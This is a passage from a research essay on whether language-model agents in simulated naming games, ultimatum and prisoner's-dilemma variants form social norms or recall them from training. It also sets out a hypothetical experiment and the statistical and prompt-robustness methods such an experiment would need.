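Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a group preference that its members don't show when tested alone. Llama 3's agents slightly favoured Q at first, choosing it 2,565 times and M 2,435 times, but M won every run. An individual preference too small to detect therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although even a slight preference decides the outcome in the classical naming game, where the agents follow a few simple rules instead of running on a language model.

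### A preference that appears with experience

The bias appears in how an agent responds to its record of past interactions. With Llama 3.1, an agent that matched its first partner repeats the same letter about 99% of the time, and one that failed to match nearly always switches to its partner's letter. Up to this point, the agent treats the letters Q and M almost alike.

After two failures, agents no longer treat the two letters alike. Suppose an agent played M and then Q, and its partner chose the other letter both times. It picks M next with a probability of 0.848. An agent with the mirror-image record, Q and then M, should pick Q equally often, but it does so with a probability of only 0.451. Averaged over the records that agents are likely to have by their third encounter, the probability of picking M is 0.563. That makes M more common, so more agents succeed with it and repeat it.

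The group's preference is therefore already in the trained model, as a response to certain records of past encounters, and the group's play produces those records. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the models with a table of the model's probability of choosing each word, given each possible record. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different records, including the shorter ones from before its memory fills. Groups simulated from this table alone produced results that closely matched those of groups running on the models themselves.

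Flint and colleagues replaced the model with a table so that they could simulate very large groups. They tested 11 pairs of words and four models. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of 24 Qwen or Phi agents favoured "her" and groups of 24 GPT-4o or Llama agents favoured "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies. In a small group, chance events early on can lead the agents to agree on the less favoured word. These events matter less as the group grows, and beyond a certain size every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

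Above this threshold, anyone with the table could predict the winner before the agents interact. They still need to do so to reach agreement, but training has already determined what they will agree on. Anagnou and Salge therefore count the outcome as a norm only below the threshold, where another run could end differently.

### Groups that change their minds

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could overturn an established convention. They started with groups in which every agent's record contained only one letter, then introduced agents that always chose the other letter. The table shows how many of these agents were needed to overturn the convention.

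| Model | Group size | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Experiments with people have found that a minority of about 25% can overturn a norm. Most of the models needed a larger minority to overturn M, the letter they favoured anyway. Llama 3.1 needed no minority to overturn Q, because a group in which everyone used Q switched to M by itself.

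### What the models know about the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be recalling how such games turn out. Data leakage means that the test material, or its answers, appeared in a model's training data. Language models are trained on papers about coordination, so agents that reach agreement might be reproducing published results.

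To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 of them the rules, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known social science model or theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the convergence.

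Barrie and Törnberg conclude that one can't tell from the agents' behaviour whether they are organising themselves or mirroring their training data. They doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because its structure would remain recognisable. One remedy would be an entirely new game that is still interesting as a model of human behaviour, but they consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data.

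The test is clearer evidence of recognition than of recall. Its first question prompts the model to look for a resemblance, which an agent in the game has no particular reason to do. The second doesn't require memory of the literature. The rules state that matching is rewarded and mismatching is penalised, so a model that had never read about coordination games could work out that it should repeat what succeeded.

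Barrie and Törnberg also point to a rule in the simulation's code that drops the alternatives after a match, which would make repeating a letter automatic. This rule can't explain collective bias, though, because it applies equally to Q and M.

### Two players or twenty-four

To examine what the models had recognised, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. The models always answered that they were playing against one player. Their advice to repeat a successful choice forever makes sense in a two-player game, but it would prevent a larger group from agreeing. For example, if two agents match on F in the first round, another two match on J, and all four follow the advice, the group can never settle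 on one letter. The groups in the simulation did converge, so agents must have abandoned letters that had worked for them.

A model that recognises a coordination game also cannot infer from this which letter will win, because every letter has the same payoffs. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that if agents were merely carrying out a known solution, committed minorities should fail to overturn a convention, because the known solution is to keep an established one. They also cite Llama 3.1's switch from Q to M in a group where everyone already agreed.

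They concede that other games are more exposed to data leakage. In informal tests in early 2024 with the ultimatum game, a well-known bargaining game, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

### Scripts, strategies and favourite letters

Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement alone is weak evidence that a group's members learned how to coordinate during the game. An agent that repeats what worked, and follows its partner after a failure, will help a group converge, and a model can pick up this strategy from its training text.

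Knowledge of the game does not explain the more specific results. Nothing in the coordination literature implies that M should beat Q, or that one stubborn agent in 48 can overturn a convention in one model while another needs 16 in 24. The reply shows that the agents do not follow a fixed script.

But it does not show that training had little influence on the outcome. We would expect Llama 3.1 to switch to M if its trained responses favour M. Agents may give way to a minority because they tend to copy recent partners, and that tendency may also come from training. The agents learn during the game what others have been choosing, but how they respond to that information is largely fixed before they start.

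Further tests suggest that agents can form norms without familiar names or explicit payoffs. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings such as "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6", using pairs for which the model had almost no initial preference. Groups still favoured one string over the other, although training data is unlikely to include examples of anyone choosing between them. A version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions also began to favour one string after a single encounter. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 GPT-4o agents choosing among three names moved towards a shared one without any rewards. Omitting payoffs removes the prompt's clearest sign of a coordination game, though a model might still identify the kind of experiment.

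A model can also bring a social habit from training without recalling any text about it. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a model that answered a question correctly on its own often switched to a wrong answer after reading that several other participants had all given it. The other participants were only lines in a prompt and couldn't react, so no group was upholding a norm. Anagnou and Salge call this behaviour an emulated regularity because the model reproduces conformity that arose from social pressure among the people whose writing it learned from.

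Models' habit of following their peers seems to be at least partly about approval. In Bito and colleagues' simulated meeting, models followed their peers more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Similar habits could help agents agree on a name, even if they had never come across a naming game.

### Familiar games with different payoffs

An agent that is reproducing a known result should keep doing so when the result stops being profitable. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that models retrieve the solutions to standard games from textbooks and papers instead of computing them, and predicts that they will behave differently in new games whose solutions they can't have read. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a test of this kind with SILICA, a set of five games with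 published results from human players.

Bin Tareaf ran 12 open-weight models, each small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card, in four versions of each game. The first is the original. The second has a new cover story and new action names but the same payoffs, and the third also shifts the numbers. In the fourth, the payoffs no longer favour the result reported in the literature.

| Game | Known human result | Change in the fourth version |
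|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation declines, with more defection in the last round | Cooperating always pays more |
| Naming game | The group agrees on a name | Mismatches earn the reward |
| Ultimatum game | People often reject offers below about a third | Rejecting pays 40 points |
| 11–20 game | The most common request is 17 | The bonus is for asking for more than the other player, not less |

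The prisoner's dilemma produced a clear sign of recall. In the standard game, defecting is most tempting in the last round, because the other player cannot retaliate afterwards. In the fourth version, defecting only lowers an agent's own score. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. It seems to have repeated the last-round defection familiar from the standard game, even though the reason for it no longer applied. Three of the ten models with usable data showed this pattern.

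The naming game is harder to interpret. Bin Tareaf reports that rewarding mismatches did not reverse the formation of conventions, which SILICA's grading treats as a sign that the finding is robust. But if agents kept converging on a name that lost them points, they weren't responding to the payoffs, which would suggest that they recalled the convention rather than learned it.

SILICA also tests whether the models can identify each experiment from its instructions. Their ability to do so did not predict their behaviour, so in these models at least, recognising a game doesn't mean acting on training data about it.

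### Offers from 10 to 50 points

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they divide the points as proposed. If not, both normally get nothing, so a responder who only wants points should accept any offer. In the fourth version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, and so should reject any offer below 40.

Only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish calculation from a remembered human threshold, because responders should reject lower offers and accept higher ones whether they are calculating or remembering. At first, the proposer and responder ran on the same model, and in seven of nine models the responder never received an offer in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points), each presented in 20 games, for both the original and the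 fourth version.

| When rejecting pays 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Rejects up to 37, accepts from 40 | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rises | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold appears at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Threshold falls | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| Threshold stays the same | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2 |
| No clear threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |

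R1-Distill, the only model in the set trained specifically to reason, rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted higher ones. Bin Tareaf considers it the only model that set its threshold where the payoffs required. This may be unfair to Qwen2.5-7B, because a player loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40 when rejection also gives 40.

Qwen3-32B had no rejection threshold in the original game. When the payoffs changed so that rejecting low offers earned more points, it rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, because people also tend to reject offers below about a third. That is the most natural reading, but it is based on only two offers, and a model that responded to the new incentive but miscalculated could have stopped at the same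 point.

Teo's account, in which models retrieve the theoretical solution, does not quite fit this case either. In theory, a responder should accept every offer in the original game and only offers of at least 40 in the altered one. A threshold of 30 resembles the results of experiments with people, which are also in the training text. A model that recalls its training text can therefore behave differently depending on which part of the literature it draws on.

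Most of the other models show neither recall nor calculation. Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2 rejected almost every offer in the original game, where rejecting always loses points. Such problems would not show up in an average rejection rate. In the fourth version, an agent that ignores the offers and rejects them all still does at least as well as it would by accepting for seven of the nine offers.

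### Ten names in the same order

SILICA's naming game also has 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters. A group counts as having a convention once at least 95% of its last 50 encounters are matches. Six models reached a convention after 50 encounters, the earliest possible point. Bin Tareaf still had the full histories for five of them, and in these the first 20 encounters were all matches on the first name in the list. Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten.

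The agents' agreement may have come from the experiment's setup rather than from recall. All of them had seen the names in the same order, and the program entered the first name on the list whenever it could not read an agent's reply. Bin Tareaf had first concluded that the agents retrieved the convention from training, because they had no time to negotiate one.

Agents can agree this quickly without remembering an experiment or even interacting. If two agents each choose name j with probability p_j, they match with probability Σ p_j². If both choose the same favourite 90% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the other nine names, they match 81% of the time at their first meeting. A shared preference for a position in the list has the same effect if both agents see the names in the same order. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports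 that models often match one another's choices without communicating, and that they rely on cues such as the order of the options. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list.

Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Agents that had been choosing only by position would now match about one time in ten at first and have to work out a convention from there, while shuffling would make no difference to agents that had been choosing only by name.

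The results fall between these two predictions. The five models whose agents had agreed instantly now needed 75 to 129 encounters, and Gemma-2 went from 130 to 250. They still converged on the same name as before, which suggests a shared preference for the name itself. The delay shows that the common order had also helped them agree, and that without it they had to settle some differences through play. Qwen2.5-7B depended much more on the order. Without it, the model converged in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. R1-Distill agreed as quickly as before, but on E instead of A, so the order had influenced its choice of name but not its speed.

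Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the lists from the start, so this flaw doesn't affect their results. Their agents also failed to match in most of their early encounters, as one would expect without a common order.

Bin Tareaf points out that even the shuffled groups converged between two and 28 times as fast as the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 encounters. It is hard to know how much of this speed comes from shared preferences. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' study, the classical model converged about as fast as the language models, most of which agreed within about 360 encounters. The size of the speed advantage therefore seems to depend on how the comparison is set up.

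The agents also continued to respond to one another after they had agreed on a convention. In seven of SILICA's models, a committed minority of 20% to 40% overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. In one Qwen3-32B group, six committed agents converted the other 18 within 162 encounters. In two other models, the convention survived even a committed minority of 40%.

### Small models and stronger ones

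SILICA's evidence is limited. It tested no frontier models, and its finding that reasoning training makes agents follow the payoffs depends on one small model that completed only part of the tests. Bin Tareaf, the sole author, added the schedule of offers and the shuffled lists after examining the first results. These additions corrected mistakes, but nobody else has yet replicated the additions.

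Stronger models may well recognise more experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, gave six recent models the instructions from 576 published simulations and asked them to infer the purpose. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier test of older models. The earlier test covered only 39 papers, so the rise may partly reflect the choice of studies. The recent models recognised about 95% of the bargaining games, including the ultimatum game, and about 63% of the coordination games, which fits Flint Ashery and colleagues' concession that bargaining is more exposed to leakage.

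Recognition can also change what agents do. According to a theory in sociology, relationships among three people tend towards certain balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt listed all the relationships, 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced, and agents often mentioned the theory in their reasoning. The researchers then hid the theory by giving the agents more varied personalities and having them infer the relationships from conversation, and only 34.4% of the groups ended up balanced. Some of that drop may come from the personalities and conversations themselves, which could affect friendships even if the theory were absent from the agents' training data.

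A frontier model might therefore recall more than SILICA's small models did, but it might also be better at working out which choice the payoffs favour, as R1-Distill was. The fixed schedule of offers could separate these effects, because a model that recognises the ultimatum game but follows the payoffs would still reject an offer of 37 points when rejecting earns 40.

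## How should an experiment separate generalisation from memorisation?

The experiment below gives simulated agents a record, the objective, both, or neither, then tests them in new situations. It is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have run it.

### Four groups of agents

In a hypothetical building, every red door on the ground floor sets off the fire alarm and no blue door does. The occupants penalise anyone who uses a red door. Every newcomer sees a description of each door it comes to, including the door's colour, material and whether it has an alarm. The newcomer's other knowledge depends on its group.

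| | Without the objective | With the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Without the record | Door descriptions only | The occupants want to avoid false alarms |
| With the record | 200 steps of past play on the ground floor | Both |

The record shows which doors people used and who received a penalty. Scripted agents produce a single record for both groups that receive one, because newcomers that collected their own evidence might try different doors by chance. The other two groups receive an equally long log about something irrelevant, such as the lifts. Agents that aren't told the objective read a neutral sentence instead, because de la Fuente and Conmy found that even a neutral sentence can change a model's behaviour.

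All four groups can see which doors have alarms, so the objective gives agents a reason to take the alarms into account but no new information about the doors.

The tests use familiar doors and new ones upstairs. Some of the new doors follow the old pattern, in which red doors have alarms and blue doors don't, so following the literal rule ("avoid red doors") and following its purpose lead to the same choice. At other new doors, a red door has no alarm or a blue door has one, so the rule and its purpose conflict. The shortest route for each errand goes through the test door, and a longer route goes through a familiar blue door. Someone walks ahead of the newcomer, taking the test door in half the tests and the longer route in the rest.

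| What the agent does | Familiar red door, alarm | New red door, alarm | New blue door, no alarm | New red door, no alarm | New blue door, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores situations | Avoids | Uses | Uses | Uses | Uses |
| Copies others | Follows the person ahead | Follows the person ahead | Follows the person ahead | Follows the person ahead | Follows the person ahead |
| Follows the literal rule | Avoids | Avoids | Uses | Avoids | Uses |
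| Follows the purpose | Avoids | Avoids | Uses | Uses | Avoids |
| Avoids anything new | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |

On familiar doors, only the copier behaves differently from the other agents. The new red door with an alarm identifies the agent that stores situations, and the new blue door without an alarm identifies the agent that is merely cautious. The experiment needs both of the last two columns to separate the literal rule from its purpose, because an agent that uses the harmless red door might be following the purpose or might have no rule for doors it hasn't seen.

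Neither choice in the last two columns is an error, because the record contains no case of a person using a harmless red door, and some groups would penalise it while others would not. Researchers should therefore report how often agents follow the norm's purpose rather than how often they are right.

Every agent should face the same list of doors. If agents chose their own routes, many might never reach a door where the rule and its purpose conflict. Bin Tareaf had a similar problem with the ultimatum game, where most of his models never received an informative offer until he used a fixed schedule.

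Suppose agents with a record side with the purpose in 70% of conflicts if they know the objective and in 30% if they don't, a difference of 40 percentage points. If knowing the objective makes the same difference for agents without a record, its effect doesn't depend on the record. If agents that know only the objective do as well as agents that also have a record, the tests show no benefit from the group's experience. The norm should also include something the purpose leaves open, such as which of two blue doors is for entering and which for leaving, because the record should still matter there.

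Language models are trained on text about fire alarms, so they may avoid doors with alarms before they are given any information about the building. The group with neither record nor objective is included to measure how often this happens.

### A new door that resembles an old one

An agent can pass a test on new doors by relying on the most similar door in its record, for instance if a red door upstairs has an exact counterpart on the ground floor.

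A harder test uses a forbidden door that resembles a permitted one. The new door here is upstairs and has an alarm. It is a red, arched steel double door with a push bar. The table compares it with five doors in the record, leaving out the floor, since none of the five is upstairs.

| Door in the record | Penalty | Differences from the new door |
|---|---|---|
| Red, alarm, steel, single, square, knob | Yes | 3 (width, shape, handle) |
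| Red, alarm, wood, double, square, knob | Yes | 3 (material, shape, handle) |
| Red, alarm, wood, single, arched, knob | Yes | 3 (material, width, handle) |
| Red, alarm, wood, single, square, push bar | Yes | 3 (material, width, shape) |
| Blue, no alarm, steel, double, arched, push bar | No | 2 (colour, alarm) |

The new door most closely resembles the blue door, so an agent that goes by overall resemblance walks through it and breaks the norm. The four penalised doors have only their colour and their alarm in common, so an agent that looks for a single feature behind the penalties avoids the new door.

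This assumes that every feature counts equally. An agent that gives colour more weight would pass, but it would have identified a feature that matters. Before the experiment, researchers can run a simple matching program on all the test doors and keep enough of the doors it gets wrong. Nobody knows exactly which similarities a language model uses, so researchers should try several measures of similarity.

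### Controls

Each control removes one explanation for a pass or a failure.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Tell some agents the norm outright | That agents fail because they navigate or plan badly |
| Run a planner that ignores the norm | That an agent can pass because its errand happens to avoid the test door |
| Allow no learning during the test | That agents pick up the norm from the test itself |
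| Give the occupants a habit that nobody enforces | That agents copy everything the group does |
| Change the labels | That agents react to words such as "red" and "alarm" |
| Change the payoffs | That agents repeat the usual behaviour whatever it earns |
| Run a building without penalties | That agents avoid red doors for a reason unrelated to sanctions |

The agents that know the norm show how high a score the tests allow. The planner should break the norm whenever its shortest route goes through a forbidden door, as it did in NormGym. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the errands.

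To prevent learning during the test, researchers should show no penalties and restore the agent's original memory after each door. Stopping the agent from rewriting its notes is not enough, because an agent that is penalised for using one new red door could get the next one right without having generalised anything from the record.

The unenforced habit should slow the newcomer down, and researchers have to count how often the newcomer copies it.

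The building without penalties shows how many agents avoid red doors when nobody objects. It resembles a control in the debate study, where Wynn and colleagues let some newcomers see the others' reasoning whether or not the newcomers followed the norm. That control gave a baseline for how well a newcomer could answer questions when the norm didn't restrict it.

An experiment could use invented words, such as "morlish" for "red" and "tavick" for "alarm". This makes it harder for a model to rely on what it has read, but the model might still recognise the kind of problem, as Barrie and Törnberg argue about disguised games. Changing the payoffs is a stricter check. Suppose the occupants are now testing their alarms, so they want them to sound as often as possible and penalise anyone who uses a blue door. An agent that knows this and still avoids doors with alarms is probably acting on what it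 learned about fire alarms in training.

### How many episodes, and how many norms

Results from one building apply to only one norm, so researchers need many norms of the same form, each with a visible feature that can be varied separately from its purpose. They also need enough episodes, where an episode is one test at one door.

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent episodes per group is approximately

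n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, known as 80% power. For success rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 episodes per group. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for such calculations.

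A comparison of two separate groups of 150 episodes, as in Li and colleagues' tests, would detect such a difference only about 42% of the time, even if all the episodes were independent.

Episodes with the same norm are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands the norm will fail at several doors for the same reason. With m episodes per norm and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of episodes grows by the design effect, a standard correction in survey research that *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, also uses:

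design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

With three episodes per norm and a correlation of 0.5 between episodes of the same norm, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Each group then needs about 770 episodes instead of 385, or about 257 norms.

Each additional episode of the same norm adds less information than the last. With ten episodes per norm, the experiment would still need 212 norms, or 2,120 episodes per group. At this correlation, fifty norms provide at most as much information as 100 independent episodes, however many times researchers test each norm. Adding new norms is therefore more useful than adding episodes for existing ones.

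The analysis must also account for the grouping. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that, on a reading test with several questions per passage, standard errors that allowed for related questions were about three times as large as those that treated every question as independent. Even these corrected errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that, with 11 to 20, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% can have a real one of 8% to 12%. Li and colleagues' 50 norms just reach that minimum, but the 17 they held out from training do not.

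Researchers can reduce the number of norms they need by testing every group on the same norms and comparing results norm by norm. Some norms are hard for every group, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If the difficulty of norms has a correlation of 0.5 between two groups, the requirement falls from 257 norms to about 161.

Miller also warns against making the model less random just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the agent under study and can make the results noisier, because the model may start always giving answers it used to give 60% of the time.

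The crossed design also needs more data, because its most interesting question is whether the objective helps more with a record than without one. The answer is a difference between two differences, so it includes the random variation of all four groups. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between those differences takes about 785 independent episodes per group, roughly twice as many per group as a comparison of two groups.

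With four groups and five kinds of door, there are also 30 comparisons between pairs of groups. If these were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 79%. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/30, the next smallest below 0.05/29, and so on. In Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after such a correction. An experiment on norms will have far fewer episodes than that test had questions, so researchers should choose one or two main comparisons in advance and label the rest as exploratory.

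### Copies that have talked to each other

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether researchers can count eight agents in one simulation as eight independent results. They made eight copies of a Qwen model that differed only in a private document about how to divide a budget. In some runs the copies discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they never interacted. All the copies answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, at the beginning and the end.

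The copies that had talked changed their answers more than those that had not. Summed over the five personality traits, the extra change was 0.92 points in one budget scenario and 0.91 in the other, or about 0.18 points per trait. In the first scenario, all eight runs with interaction showed more change than any of the five without it (p = 0.0008). Five other models also changed more after interacting, on average over the two scenarios.

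A long history of any kind, rather than conversation in particular, may account for most of the effect. Copies that wrote to themselves for as many steps as others spent talking also changed, by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than copies that did nothing. The difference between copies that talked and copies that wrote alone was not statistically significant in either scenario.

A change in the agents' answers also doesn't prove that agents in the same run resemble one another, and the effective sample size depends on that resemblance. Zheng and colleagues measured it separately and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. At the highest value, the design effect for eight agents is about 1.9, so they provide only about as much information as four independent agents. At the lowest, agents in the same run resembled one another no more than agents from different runs.

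Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one replicate. The correlations alone don't require this rule, but it is safer because agents in one run share a history, and researchers can't know in advance how strongly that history will correlate their behaviour. An experiment with 48 groups of eight therefore has a sample size of 48, not 384.

An experiment with very few runs can't settle anything by this standard. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to assign the six results to the conditions, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. With four runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

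The building avoids most of this problem because each newcomer meets only scripted occupants, but the problem is unavoidable in experiments where language models develop their own norm. Anagnou and Salge require that a norm could have turned out differently in other runs, which a single run can't show, however many agents it contains. Even if 20 runs all end with the same norm, another outcome could have a probability of up to 14%.

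### Wording, format and order

A result may depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the norm. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per prompt version. All the agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. When the researchers wrote the persona as a descriptive bullet list instead of plain prose, the cooperation rate for pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell by 76 percentage points. The drop was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 changed by only about one point.

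A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), compared three kinds of change. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
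| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The history appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Its format mattered much less than the persona's format, and only the 6.2-point difference for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. Gemini's difference was larger, at 13.8 points, but was not significant, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect for Gemini.

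Interaction can magnify such differences. The persona's format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents with a fixed strategy, but by 75 points when two copies played each other. For DeepSeek-V3.2, interaction reduced the effect instead. A prompt that seems harmless in a building with scripted occupants may therefore have a larger effect when all the occupants are language models.

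Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, found a similar pattern when they rebuilt Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, and with that wording 35% of 20 runs settled on M. When the prompt instead addressed the model as the player, all 20 runs settled on M, and they converged three times as fast. Changing the format or order of the history kept the share between 30% and 45%. With only 20 runs, however, the uncertainty range for the original 35% is 18% to 57%, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

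Format can affect the behaviour of smaller models too. Bin Tareaf found significant effects in only 8 of 71 comparisons where he changed how information appeared but not what it contained. In one of the eight, changing the order of the two possible actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Changes to content, such as a more selfish persona, had significant effects in 56 of 111 comparisons.

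The results suggest that researchers should routinely vary the order of the options, the wording of the objective, and whether the prompt addresses the model as a participant or an observer. They should repeat the main comparison in at least two model families, because the persona results show that one model's behaviour can be a poor guide to another's. They should also present the record both as a table and as a narrative. History format had only small effects in the prisoner's dilemma, but it may matter more in the building, where the experiment measures the effect of the record itself.

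These checks needn't multiply the number of runs. Researchers can assign formats and orders at random across the norms, so that no single version of the prompt determines the result. The conclusion, for instance that the objective makes agents side with the purpose more often, must hold across versions, but the exact success rate may vary. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding before the experiment how much a conclusion may change and still count as robust, and note that finding no significant effect doesn't prove robustness.

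Researchers also have to publish the prompts, the rules for turning a reply into an action and the number of replies the program could not read. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main call to the language model.

### What agents say and what they do

Asking agents what they think the norm is takes less work than testing them at hundreds of doors, but it can't replace those tests. An agent can state a norm and still break it, or follow one without stating it, as the direct-edit module often did in the debates.

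A correct answer can also be too vague to predict behaviour. "Avoid the red doors, because they set off the alarm" fits everything in the record, but two agents could both write this and then make opposite choices at a red door without an alarm.

The answers are also hard to score. Suppose one newcomer writes that red doors are forbidden, another writes that doors with alarms are forbidden, and the record supports both equally well. A language model that grades answers by their similarity to the researchers' wording, "nobody may use red doors", would probably give the second newcomer a lower score, even though that newcomer may have understood the purpose of the norm better.

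An agent that has to write down a rule may start following it, so the question can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Researchers should therefore ask only after the last door, or ask only some of the agents and compare their choices with those of the rest.

Stated beliefs are more useful when researchers test them against behaviour. Researchers can give an agent's answer to a fresh copy of the same model that has seen neither the record nor the objective, then send the copy to the same doors. If the copy makes the same choices as the original, including where rule and purpose conflict, the answer captures most of what guided the original. If the copy chooses differently, the original was relying on something missing from its answer, possibly its memory of particular doors.
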